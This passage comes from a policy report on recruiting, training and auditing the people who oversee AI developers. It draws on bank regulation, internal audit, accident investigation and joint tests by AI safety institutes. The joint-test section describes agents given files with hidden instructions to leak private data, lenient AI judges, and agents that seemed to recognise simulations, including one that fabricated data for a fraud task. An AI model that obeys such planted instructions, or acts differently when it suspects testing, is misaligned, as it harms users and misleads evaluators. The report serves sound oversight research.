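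*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) traces the careers of American bank regulators through a large set of public CVs. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, though even more people joined the regulators at those times. This fits the idea that banks pay for expertise, which is worth most to them when regulators are strict. If regulators got industry jobs by being lenient, they should have left mostly when enforcement was light.

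The CVs also show that regulators lose more people in economic booms, and that employees' stays have tended to get shorter over time, especially among the better educated. This may be the more worrying result for AI regulators, because the AI industry is booming and the people they most need have the most alternatives. But flows of people across whole states can't show whether a particular examiner was lenient with a bank.

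In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) found that after financial firms hired former regulators, measures of the firms' risk fell and signs of risk management increased. The new employees seem to have brought useful skills, but firms choose when to hire. A bank whose board has just decided to be more careful might cut its risk and hire a former regulator in the same quarter, in which case the hire would wrongly appear to have reduced the risk.

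DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) across 284 civil cases from 1990 to 2007. Lawyers who later took private jobs mostly seem to have enforced the law harder, presumably to show their ability, though there was some evidence that those based in Washington enforced it less hard. The prospect of a private job can apparently strengthen or weaken enforcement, depending on what the next employer wants to see.

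KPMG hired people from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American regulator of company auditors, and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board was about to inspect. The firm could then improve only those audits, without needing a lenient inspector. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019, as the SEC announced in *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data and Cheating on Training Exams*.

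Cheating on KPMG's internal training exams is relevant to anyone designing certificates. Auditors shared answers, and some changed a server setting so that they could pass with less than 25% of the answers correct. Former evaluators who join an AI developer could also undermine tests, because they would remember which private tests their old employer uses. A regulator can limit this risk by replacing its tests when an evaluator leaves.

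Rotation also lets researchers study leniency. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many American banks at intervals fixed in advance, so a bank's condition affects both supervisors' ratings about equally. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The state supervisors' leniency seemed to come from concern for the local economy and, to some extent, from weaker resources. The paper found no support for the idea that they were lenient in order to get industry jobs. Overseers can be lenient for innocent reasons, which a cooling-off period does not address.

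### What would separate the two

The number of recorded faults depends on how many faults exist and what share of them inspectors report. Suppose an AI developer has 20 faulty safeguards and an assessor reports 10 of them. The developer then hires one of the assessor's colleagues, and at the next assessment the assessor reports 6. The new employee could have repaired 8 safeguards, with the assessor still reporting half of the remaining 12, or all 20 could still be faulty, with the assessor now reporting only 30%.

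A second team can separate them by examining the same evidence without seeing the first team's results. If the first team finds a faults, the second finds b, and c faults appear on both lists, then the total is roughly

N ≈ a × b / c

This works because c/b, the share of the second team's faults that the first team also found, estimates the first team's detection rate. Dividing a by that rate gives the total.

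| | First team | Second team | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hire | 10 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| After, if the safeguards improved | 6 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| After, if the first team went soft | 6 | 10 | 3 | 20 |

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. It also assumes the teams search independently. If both learned from the same mentors and overlook the same kind of fault, their lists will overlap too much and the estimated total will be too low, so the second team should come from somewhere else.

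A field experiment also supports repeat inspections. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the repeat measurements did alone, but it's still better evidence about leniency than any count of who changed jobs.

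The career studies make it look unlikely that regulators are routinely lenient in exchange for industry jobs, but they can't rule out the milder pressure to stay on good terms that METR's Rif Saurous described. A total ban on moves between regulators and industry would therefore deprive AI oversight of a lot of skill to prevent something that may be uncommon. Paying for second assessments would address leniency whatever its cause.

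### What carries over to AI

Nilsen reports that the average American nuclear plant is about 42 years old. AI models change so often that what a trainee learned about a model at the start of the NRC's 24-month training would be of little use by the end.

The NRC's refresher schedule would also be far too slow. Its 72 hours over three years come to 24 hours a year, or 4 hours per model for a developer that releases one every two months. That might be enough time to read the documentation, but not to also try the new model.

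AI developers also lack an equivalent of technical specifications. A nuclear inspector can compare a pump's condition with a limit that the NRC approved and that the plant can't change on its own. AI developers largely write and revise their own safety policies, so an AI inspector has to record which version of a policy applied on which day before deciding whether anyone broke it.

Much of this training path doesn't depend on reactors, though. Trainees could learn at any developer to read logs, receive an allegation and check a company's statements against its records, and these skills would still be useful several models later. The phases would also carry over to AI, with a few weeks of preparation, some months of supervised work and then an apprenticeship on site.

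| Part of the NRC's path | Version for AI | How often to renew the material |
|---|---|---|
| Study of regulations and approved limits | The law and the developer's own safety policy | When either changes |
| Reactor courses and simulator | Models and logs with planted faults | Every few months |
| Daily review of logs and fault reports | Monitor alarms, discarded test runs, reports from employees | Rarely |
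| Manager's check on site | A supervisor watches the trainee question a real result | Rarely |
| Board with prepared scenarios | A test report with hidden flaws, or none | New cases for every board |
| Refresher training every three years | A short session after each major release | Every two months or so |

San Onofre suggests that those sessions should teach inspectors which changes a developer may make without new tests, and how to check that it hasn't treated a large change as a small one. A new model will usually get attention, but a new tool for an existing model or a quietly replaced monitor may not.

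The limit on a stay should probably be much shorter than ten years. An AI inspector who started in 2016 would have begun before anyone had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Suppose she needs six months to learn how a developer works. If she stays T years, the share of her stay when she knows the company well is

1 − 0.5/T

An inspector who needs six months to learn a developer's systems has 50% of a one-year stay left for useful work, 83% of a three-year stay and 95% of a ten-year stay. Extending the stay from one year to three adds 33 percentage points. Extending it from three years to ten adds only 12, and gives her seven more years to make friends at the company. A three-year limit, with a few months of overlap between inspectors, seems a reasonable place to start. If learning the systems takes longer than six months, the limit should be longer too.

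The annual week at another site would be harder to copy for AI evaluators. The NRC can send a resident inspector to any plant it regulates, but an embedded evaluator needs permission from a second developer, which will worry about its secrets. A government inspector with a legal right of entry could visit a second developer more easily. Until such inspectors exist, evaluators could spend the week on a colleague's old case, with the company's name removed.

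Both industries combine generalists on site with visiting specialists, and this would suit AI oversight too. An experienced auditor could stay at the developer and track its decisions, while model evaluators visit for major releases and suspicious results. But the case of the 65 examiners at JPMorgan shows the risk of making every resident a generalist. At least one person on site has to understand the models well enough to know when to call in the evaluators.

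As at MATS, the supply of mentors would limit growth. If each member of a six-person evaluation team spent one day a week with an apprentice, the team would lose a fifth of its working time and could train six people. If the apprenticeship took a year and all six finished it, twelve people could then teach.

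## Lending engineers to a company's own audit team

Most large companies have an internal audit team, which checks the company's controls and reports to senior managers and the board. At an AI developer, this team can borrow an engineer from elsewhere in the company instead of hiring one. The engineer already knows how the developer works, which an outside inspector may need months to learn, so the team gains some of the technical knowledge it lacks almost immediately. The drawback is that the engineer has to judge people she will soon work with again.

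### Guests and rotations

The practice is old, and *Non-auditors in the internal audit function*, by Hendrix, Wai and colleagues, defines auditors' terms for its variants. A guest auditor has a career elsewhere and joins the team for one or more audits. A rotational auditor joins for one to five years and intends to leave for another role. A subject matter expert helps with part of an audit because she knows the topic. The audit team gains knowledge it lacks, and the people who go back understand risks and controls better.

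Rotation through internal audit is common in big companies. *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality* (Christ, Masli and colleagues, 2015) cites a 2009 finding that a majority of Fortune 500 companies systematically move internal auditors into management. *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function* (Messier, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011) reports that over half of all companies with an internal audit team do this. Some of these companies hire auditors to promote them later, and others give current employees a short stint in audit before a promotion.

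These figures are old and count future managers, not engineers who return to their previous jobs. Guest auditors from inside the company seem to be rarer. IIA-Australia's *Guest Auditors* (2022) says the practice is not widespread and that many audit teams get technical expertise from outside firms.

### What rotation does to audits

External auditors, who check a company's accounts for its shareholders, can save time by relying on the internal audit team's work. Messier and colleagues found that external auditors charge higher fees to companies that use internal audit as a training ground for managers. In an experiment, external auditors considered internal auditors in such teams less objective than other internal auditors, though no less competent. This may explain the higher fees, since external auditors presumably redo more of the work themselves and bill for it.

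That experiment measured external auditors' beliefs, whereas Christ and colleagues looked for actual harm. They interviewed 11 heads of internal audit and two chairs of audit committees (the board committees that oversee audits), then tested what they heard against archival data. Companies that rotated their internal auditors had significantly lower financial reporting quality. Several controls reduced the harm, including consistent leadership or supervision of the audit team and oversight by the audit committee.

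Companies choose whether to rotate their audit staff, so rotation may not have caused all of this. A company that treats audit as a temporary step towards a better job may also care less about its accounts. Hendrix and colleagues cite another study, from 2013, which linked rotation to lower audit quality, especially when the head of audit also rotated. But that study counted audit experience as part of quality, and staff who rotate have less of it almost by definition.

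Rotation could do harm even if everyone were skilled. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* points out that an auditor who hopes for a job in management may avoid reporting problems to please the people who will offer it. Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018) tested this in *An Experimental Investigation*. Auditors in training-ground teams shifted their risk assessments towards management's preferences when they reported to senior managers instead of the audit committee. These auditors also made investment recommendations that suited management. Unexpectedly, auditors in the experiment gave the audit committee more favourable recommendations than they gave management, so sending every report to the board may not solve the problem.

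The research on bank regulators examined whether they favoured companies that might later hire them. An engineer lent to the audit team has a more definite reason to be lenient, because she already knows which manager will write her next performance review.

Practitioners are much more positive about these arrangements. Hendrix and colleagues interviewed 19 people from 17 organisations that borrow staff for audits, and the interviewees consistently said that borrowing improved quality. Most of them ran the audit teams, so they were unlikely to call their own scheme a failure. Still, the research mostly covers financial reporting, while the interviewees were thinking of operational audits. Checking how a developer trains and monitors its models is closer to an operational audit.

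Managers also seem more willing to listen to auditors who are in the role temporarily. Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues (2018), in *The Value to Management of Using the Internal Audit Function*, surveyed 355 heads of audit, who thought senior managers were more likely to use recommendations from training-ground auditors. Two experiments, one with 147 executives and one with 47 online workers, supported this view. The main reason was that managers thought these auditors had more natural ability. An AI researcher would probably also take criticism of her code more seriously from another engineer than from an accountant.

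### A training engineer on loan for a year

Suppose a developer lends an engineer from its reinforcement-learning team to internal audit for the whole of 2027. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) presume that an auditor's objectivity is impaired if she gives assurance on an activity she was responsible for in the previous 12 months. The engineer left her team on 31 December 2026, so the presumption covers her old work until the loan ends.

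Lengthening the loan to two years wouldn't help much, because the engineer could then audit her old team in the second year, just before rejoining it. The 12-month rule covers only past work, and the standards include only a general requirement to avoid conflicts of interest. The company should add a specific rule that, throughout the loan, she can't audit the team she will return to or any manager who will decide her pay or promotion.

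Companies in other industries can avoid conflicts of interest by assigning guest auditors away from their own teams. IIA NL's *Non-Traditional Auditors* describes a company that uses guests in their own field but in another part of the business or another country. But an AI developer may have only one team that trains its largest models, and much of the company depends on what that team produces, so recusal rules out more audits for a lent engineer than it would at a manufacturer with twenty factories.

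| Audit in 2027 | May she join? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Her old team's training runs | No | She did some of the work and will return to the team |
| Tests before the release of a model she helped to train | No | A bad result would reflect on her |
| Another team's removal of dangerous material from training data | Yes | She can read the code and had no part in it |
| Monitoring of the AI agents that employees use | Yes, except for agents her old team runs | She knows how engineers use agents in practice |
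| Protection of model weights (the files that make up a trained model) | Yes, alongside a security specialist | She knows who needs access, but perhaps not how attackers get in |

If an engineer is recused from auditing her old team, the auditors can still interview her about it as they would any other employee, and check her answers against the records.

A permanent auditor should lead every audit that a borrowed engineer joins. In some of the organisations that Hendrix and colleagues studied, permanent staff keep the final say on scope, deal with senior people, write the report and check that managers fix the problems, while borrowed staff do the fieldwork. In the data audit, the engineer would read the filtering code, check whether the filter ran on every source, and interview the people who maintain it.

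Say the engineer finds that the filter skipped 3 of 200 sources. The team tells her they were unimportant, so she rates the fault as minor. The lead auditor can't read the code, but she can ask how much text the three sources contain and who decided to skip them. If they contain a fifth of all the text, the rating is plainly wrong. The lead auditor should also apply a severity scale she wrote before the audit, and keep a list of every finding the engineer drops, with the reason. If the engineer is going easy on colleagues, the signs will probably appear in that list before they appear in the report.

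The lead auditor will still miss some purely technical mistakes, so a second engineer from an unrelated team should review the findings. After every audit, one team in IIA NL's research holds a session where colleagues challenge rotational auditors on their decisions.

The engineer also needs audit training. Hendrix and colleagues found that introductory courses lasted between part of a day and a week, and covered subjects such as sampling, interviewing and report writing. That is very short compared with the months an American nuclear inspector spends on the basics, and it only makes sense if the lead auditor supervises the engineer closely.

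### Pay and the return

The standards warn against basing an auditor's pay mainly on the opinions of the managers she audits, or on the number of problems she finds. The head of audit should therefore write the engineer's review for the year. The head of audit should not also be on loan. If the company rotates that post, FM Magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* reports advice that the audit committee help choose and evaluate the person. The committee should also look closely at how the audit plan treats the department the head came from and expects to rejoin.

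Shares are harder to deal with. The Journal of Accountancy's *Internal audit research* describes a survey of heads of audit at companies listed in New York, which drew usable answers from 183 organisations. About 81% gave internal auditors incentive pay, and 64% of those (about half of all respondents) included stock or options. Incentive pay linked to company performance was associated with higher external audit fees, another sign that outsiders trust such teams less.

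Barring shareholders from the audit team, as Kalkar and colleagues propose for outside assessments, would probably exclude most of a developer's experienced engineers. The company can instead record the engineer's holdings and fix her bonus before the loan begins, so that she doesn't lose any of it if her findings delay a release. She would still have an interest in the share price, which is a good reason for outside assessors to repeat some of the internal team's work.

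Before the engineer starts, the company should state in writing which post she will return to. IIA NL reports that one organisation makes board members responsible for placing auditors back in the business. If she later becomes interested in a different team, she should tell the head of audit and stop auditing that team straight away. When she leaves, she will know what the auditors plan to inspect next, so they should draw new samples and change their schedule.

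The company can also give an engineer on loan more to gain from honesty. In IIA NL's research, rotational auditors who had challenged the status quo were more likely to get desirable management posts afterwards, and the organisation talked about this openly. A few visible promotions like these may do more to keep engineers objective than an annual declaration of independence.

### Auditing what engineers understand

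A recent proposal would give lent engineers a more demanding job. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that human approval of this work is meaningless if the approvers don't understand it. They propose that auditors question the approvers directly, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis.

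The auditors follow the company's experiments, code changes and planned releases, and choose one piece of work to examine, such as a change to how a model is trained. They prepare without telling the team responsible, then call its members to a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. The team may use AI tools to find and display its work but not to produce answers. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it fails.

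At least one person in the room must be able to answer each question about design, implementation and process. The team must also show that it considered the results with reasonable care. Nobody has to explain why the model behaves as it does beyond what the industry generally knows. If the team fails, the company pauses the release of anything that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team fixes the problem. The team can appeal to a review board.

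Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for frontier developers that does this, so nobody can say how well it would work. The auditors would need technical qualifications equal to those of subject experts, because an accountant couldn't tell a good answer from one that was merely fluent. They would be introduced to the work as a new technical employee would be, and the company would rotate them so that new people periodically examine each team. They may use AI tools to prepare, but they must run the meeting from their own understanding.

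The scheme is meant mainly for outside auditors who spend long periods inside a developer, but it also allows an internal team. Bodkin and colleagues note that moving research staff into audit would bring in the necessary knowledge. Auditors would have to recuse themselves from any work in which they had a meaningful role as contributor or supervisor. On its own, this rule would let a lent engineer audit a close colleague's project if she had no part in it. The rule about her future team matters even more here, because a failing grade can stop a release by her colleagues. Bodkin and colleagues would keep failures out of performance reviews, which should make it a little easier for her to fail a friend's work.

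### Finding and keeping the auditors

The number of auditors needed depends on how rare failures are. If 25% of projects would fail, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues call 17 audits a modest budget, and suggest that auditors look for warning signs when failures are rarer.

They don't say how many staff the audits would need, but we can estimate it roughly. If two auditors spend five working days on each audit, 17 audits take 170 days of work. A quarter has about 60 working days, so three people could do them. Ninety audits would take 900 days, or 15 people, more than twice as many as METR has at Anthropic.

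Only a developer could find 15 such people quickly, but each of them would otherwise be building models. An engineer may also be reluctant to go, because a year away from a developer that releases a model every two months means missing about six releases. Hendrix and colleagues cite research in which strong performers became more interested in internal audit if the work would be less tedious, while money motivated weak performers. A bonus could therefore attract weaker engineers. The work itself is at least less tedious than testing expense claims, because it involves questioning colleagues about difficult designs.

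The company could instead train the auditors it already has, who don't expect to return to an engineering team. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Internal Audit Upskilling for Critical AI Capabilities*, from July 2026, describes how the insurer MetLife does this. Its boot camps teach auditors to use AI in their own work, and separate "Auditing AI" workshops have them test basic governance controls on a real case from the company. This suits an insurer that uses AI in its business, but it wouldn't prepare auditors to question the people who train a frontier model.

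Even the engineers may soon not understand code well enough. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite randomised experiments in which software developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well. An engineer who has supervised AI agents for two years may understand the code as poorly as the team she examines. Before lending her, the company could put her through a comprehension audit of her own last project, and a failure would be useful information about both her and the project.

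### What a certificate reveals about internal auditors

Anthropic and OpenAI both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates that cover model development, according to Bodkin and colleagues. The standard requires a company to audit its own AI management system at planned intervals and to choose impartial auditors, so both companies must have employees or contractors who do these audits. A certificate doesn't show how many auditors there are, whether any of them has trained a model, or whether they are on loan from the teams they check.

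Both companies have also published figures on how much of their research AI does and how productive their staff are. Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of these figures measures whether the staff understand the work. The closest is how often people have to step in while an AI agent is working, but someone who doesn't understand a program can still step in when it crashes.

A developer could fill part of this gap with a paragraph in its next risk report giving the number of internal auditors, the share who can run a model test, the share who will return to a research team, and the name of the board committee that reads their reports. This information would not help a competitor train a model, and an embedded evaluator could check it in an afternoon.

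## Joint work and visits among audit offices and accident investigators

National audit offices, air accident investigators and government AI institutes learn from their counterparts abroad because they often have no engineer at home they can borrow. A developer's internal auditors, by contrast, can borrow one from another team. How much visiting staff learn depends on how much of the work they do themselves.

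### Peer reviews, parallel audits and fellowships

In a peer review, auditors from one or more national audit offices examine how another office works and recommend changes. They might take ten finished audits and check whether the evidence in the files supports the published conclusions. The reviewers see working papers that an office rarely shows outsiders, and the office gets criticism from people who know the job. But a review team that has never audited an algorithm probably won't notice if the host office audits algorithms badly.

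In a parallel audit, several offices audit the same subject in their own countries at about the same time. Each uses its own staff and reports to its own parliament, but they agree on questions beforehand and compare findings afterwards. If five offices audit systems used to detect benefit fraud, an auditor who has never examined such a system can ask a colleague abroad how she tested the one in her country.

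An exchange fellowship places an auditor in another office for weeks or months, often with a project to bring back to their own office. It resembles a secondment, but its main purpose is for the visitor to learn.

### A shared guide to machine-learning audits

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published a shared guide in November 2020, according to AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms* (2020). The Norwegian office wrote it with data scientists from the other four, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*. (INTOSAI is the international association of audit offices.)

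Each of the five offices had little experience, but together they had enough to start with. Britain's NAO said in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that it wasn't finding many machine-learning models in government decisions, though it expected more. The German federal audit office's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* says the guide is based on earlier audits of ordinary software projects, pilot audits of machine learning, and published research.

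The guide lists risks to audit and ways to test for them, and includes a spreadsheet that leads the auditor through the work. The AI Standards Hub says the guide is for auditors who know some quantitative methods but aren't machine-learning experts.

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to choose claims for investigation. An auditor who knows some statistics can compare the model's past predictions with what investigators found and discover, without understanding the model, that it wrongly flagged 4% of honest claims from men and 9% from women. To find out why the rates differ, she has to examine the training data and the code, or bring in someone who can. The guide lets an auditor do more of the checking herself, but she will still need an evaluator for the hardest part.

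In 2021 the Dutch office developed its own, broader framework, which covers simple rule-based systems as well as machine learning, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*. The broader scope makes sense if, as in Britain, most government algorithms aren't machine learning. The office applied the framework to nine government algorithms in 2022. It also began working with the government's internal auditors and two professional bodies, which were eager to audit algorithms but lacked methods, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*. A webinar about the Dutch audit attracted over 300 people.

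The five offices updated their shared guide in 2023. Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, drew on the guide and the Dutch framework for its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*. Its questions include whether an agency reassesses an algorithm's risks at fixed intervals, and whether the assessment covers data preparation and the surrounding IT. Most are about how an agency manages its system. They would also work fairly well at a frontier developer, but an auditor would need other methods to judge an AI agent's behaviour.

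### How accident investigators train

Air accident investigators have the same problem of scarce cases and have dealt with it for longer. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, publishes training guidance for them. Its older guidance, Circular 298, divided training into four phases: initial training, on-the-job training, basic courses, then advanced courses and additional training.

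ICAO's *Manual on Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation Training* (2024) replaced that guidance. It divides training into two phases, basic and advanced, and includes a model of the competencies an investigator needs. By the end, a trainee should be able to lead the investigation of a major accident involving a large airliner.

AIB Ghana's *Investigator Training Manual* (2025) follows the new arrangement. Its basic training includes familiarisation, a first formal course and on-the-job training, and its advanced training adds a further course and specialist subjects. AAIB Mongolia's *Training Manual* (2026) keeps the four older phases but adds chapters on competencies and individual development plans.

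Much of the first phase covers authority and procedure. Jordan's aviation regulator, CARC, trains new investigators in aviation law, international agreements and its arrangements with other organisations. It gives seconded investigators the same training. This is a good rule for AI as well, because an engineer on loan to an AI regulator should know what she may demand from a developer before she visits its office.

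ICAO treats formal courses as a complement to learning on the job and doesn't endorse any particular course. It wants investigators to be impartial, persistent and tactful. A senior colleague can observe those qualities during an investigation, whereas a classroom exam would measure them badly.

Many countries have too few accidents to justify employing full-time investigators. A regional paper from ICAO recommends that these countries choose qualified people and train them before an accident happens. Cranfield University's *The need for new training guidelines* argues that even full-time investigators receive little training compared with other aviation professionals, although aircraft are becoming more complicated and investigations are taking longer.

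### Taking part in another country's investigation

Under Annex 13, ICAO's international rules for accident investigation, the country where an accident happens normally runs the investigation. The operator's country and the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and manufactured may each appoint an accredited representative, who can bring advisers. These representatives can visit the site, examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, see the relevant evidence and join meetings about the findings. A country whose citizens died may send an expert with narrower rights.

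Visiting investigators do real work on the case. Those from the manufacturer's country may know how a valve should behave, those from the airline's country may know how the crew trained, and the host has the wreckage. A junior investigator who comes as an adviser can watch the others decide which explanation to abandon, which is hard to reproduce in a course where the answer is already known.

For a country with few accidents, this can make the difference between seeing a major investigation and never seeing one. Suppose it has one major accident every ten years on average, at random, and an investigator stays in the job for five. Her chance of never working on one is

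e^(−5/10) ≈ 0.61

or 61%. If ten such countries let each other's investigators take part in every case, the combined rate is one a year, and her chance of missing them all falls to e^(−5), or about 0.7%.

Annex 13 doesn't create such a pool on its own, because a country's right to take part in an investigation depends on its connection to the accident. The United States and France, which design many of the world's airliners, are connected to accidents nearly everywhere. A small country with one airline may have to ask for an invitation as an observer. Another option is a regional investigation body, on which ICAO publishes a separate manual.

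AI seems to have no comparable rule. When a model from one country attacks a company in another, the victim's government has no automatic right to join the developer's investigation. The three outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack could do so because OpenAI let them in. A government that negotiates access to the next investigation could ask for one extra place for a trainee, provided the trainee has work to do beyond sitting in on meetings.

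### Three joint tests by government AI institutes

Government AI institutes have worked together mostly by running tests. Their network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has published three joint exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares what each member did in them. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third exercise, which had 70 named contributors.

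| | Late 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan for languages; UK for hacking | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; UK for hacking |
| Subject | School maths, reading, and general knowledge in 14 languages | Harmful answers in ten languages; hacking | AI agents in nine languages; hacking by agents |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Two unnamed models in each part |
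| Size | Three public benchmarks | Over 6,000 translated prompts in the language tests | 156 tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks |

The three institutes in the pilot knew that two of their benchmarks were probably too easy, but used them anyway to learn how to run a test together, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Their experts met weekly. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* reports that each team recorded its choices during the work. They needed those records because small differences in method can change a result, which TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* lists among the lessons of the exercise.

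In the second exercise, Singapore ran most of the language tests on its own platform, and Japan and Australia independently repeated parts of them, as *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* concludes that a shared system makes joint testing more efficient. A shared system also hides some mistakes that separate teams would expose, which is a good reason to have someone repeat part of the work elsewhere.

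The third exercise tested agents with simulated tools, such as a pretend email account. In some tasks, the user asked for help with fraud. In others, the request was harmless, but a file contained hidden instructions to send private data to a stranger. Singapore ran the main tests, and institutes then labelled the results in their own languages. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

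### What the teams learned about method

The participants used AI models to judge each agent's behaviour and found that the verdicts differed from those of human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and language. The AI judges were usually too lenient. In one task, an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless.

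Reviewers of the same transcript also sometimes disagreed about whether the agent had done any harm. Some gave every result a pass or a fail, while others often wrote "NA". From the same evidence, Canada's team put one model's English pass rate at 57% and France's team put it at 60%. The "NA" results could explain this gap, though the actual cause may be different. If 89 of Seah and colleagues' 156 tasks passed, the rate would be 57%, but it would be 60% (89/148) if one team left out eight results marked "NA".

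Chance creates a larger uncertainty. With one run of 156 tasks, the approximate 95% margin of error around 57% is

1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / 156) ≈ 0.078

or almost 8 percentage points either way. The same model passed 47% of tasks in Farsi. If the two sets of results were independent, the margin for the difference between them would be about 11 points, so a ten-point gap could be chance. Both languages used the same tasks, and a task-by-task comparison could give a sharper answer.

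Canada's Farsi reviewers also caught a misleading result, in which one model looked safer in Farsi than in English on tasks involving private data. After reading what the agent had done, they concluded that it often failed to follow the malicious instructions because it couldn't use the translated tools properly. An engineer who didn't read Farsi might have reported these failures as a working safeguard. The reviewers expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

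In the third exercise, the institutes used two AI judges instead of one. They also kept the judges' verdicts off the reviewers' main labelling sheet, because participants in the second exercise had worried that the verdicts would influence reviewers. That worry seems justified, given the American students who copied an AI helper's labels.

In the hacking tests, one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in the harder benchmark. The teams doubled the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, but the success rate barely changed. The model had mostly been repeating itself without making progress. Testing a higher limit is still reasonable, but reaching a step or token limit doesn't prove that more time would have helped.

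They also found simple mistakes. The instructions for one task were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and this error caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of trouble with the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's.

Some lessons concern how realistic the tests are. A simulated search tool rejected the ordinary GitHub commands that agents tried, so the test penalised them for knowing how the real site works. Other agents seemed to recognise that they were in a simulation. One made up personal data for a fraudulent application and added advice about using simulations ethically.

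Even the finished report contains an error. Its analysis shows that Model E did worse when the testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, but its list of key findings attributes the decline to Model F. A careful auditor could catch this without running a model, by tracing each key finding back to the evidence.

### Who got to run the tests

Adan and colleagues' comparison comes closest to evaluating these exercises as training. The table uses their records for the members that didn't lead part of the third exercise.

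| Institute | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Ran its own tests in Mandarin | Ran hacking tests |
| France | Labelled results and supplied a hacking benchmark | Wrote tasks and ran its own variations |
| South Korea | Labelled and translated | Ran tests with different temperatures and model sizes |
| EU AI Office | Commented on the analysis | Ran hacking tests |
| Japan | Helped to lead and ran its own tests | Translated and labelled |
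| Canada | Translated and labelled | Translated, labelled and analysed hacking records |
| Kenya | Labelled | Wrote ten fraud tasks, labelled and analysed hacking records |

France, South Korea and the EU AI Office went from no recorded model runs to running tests within about five months. They may have learned how in that time, or they may have had the skill all along. Adan and colleagues point out that the reports could also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

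Kenya went from labelling answers to writing tasks about phishing and impersonation, and its staff are credited as co-authors. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method. Canada, a much richer country, has no recorded model runs either, so money doesn't fully explain how the work is divided. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and at least one part of the test to lead. This would help most with training, because people who only receive finished transcripts get no practice working out why a run crashed.

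Interpreting results matters as well as running models. Canada's reviewers probably understood the Farsi results better than the people who ran the tests. An auditor might learn more from labelling fifty difficult transcripts and defending her decisions than from running a program that an engineer prepared, though ideally she would do both.

As of October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no joint exercise published by the network since July 2025. The network changed its name in late 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. It still has ten members, including the United States, which didn't take part in the third exercise.

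Since then its members have put more effort into written guidance. They met in Seoul in summer 2026 and completed their first best-practice document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance, published on 24 July as the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), is meant to help outside evaluators and covers choosing benchmarks, elicitation, comparable settings, logs and common faults. The members plan to turn to agents next. Guidance can reach many more people than a joint exercise, but reading that they should check the test environment doesn't give beginners practice at finding faults like the misnamed file.

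### What a participant can do afterwards

The table compares these formats by the work a participant does. The comparison is a judgement based on those tasks, since Adan and colleagues studied roles and didn't test anyone's skills.

| Format | What she does | What she can probably do afterwards | How her employer could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | Watches colleagues and asks questions | Explain how another office works and whom to call | Ask her to improve one procedure at home |
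| Joint exercise, labelling results | Judges transcripts and defends her labels | Spot a misleading score in a subject or language she knows | Give her new transcripts with known answers |
| Joint exercise, running models | Sets up tests and repairs failures | Repeat a similar test without help | Have her run it again on another model |
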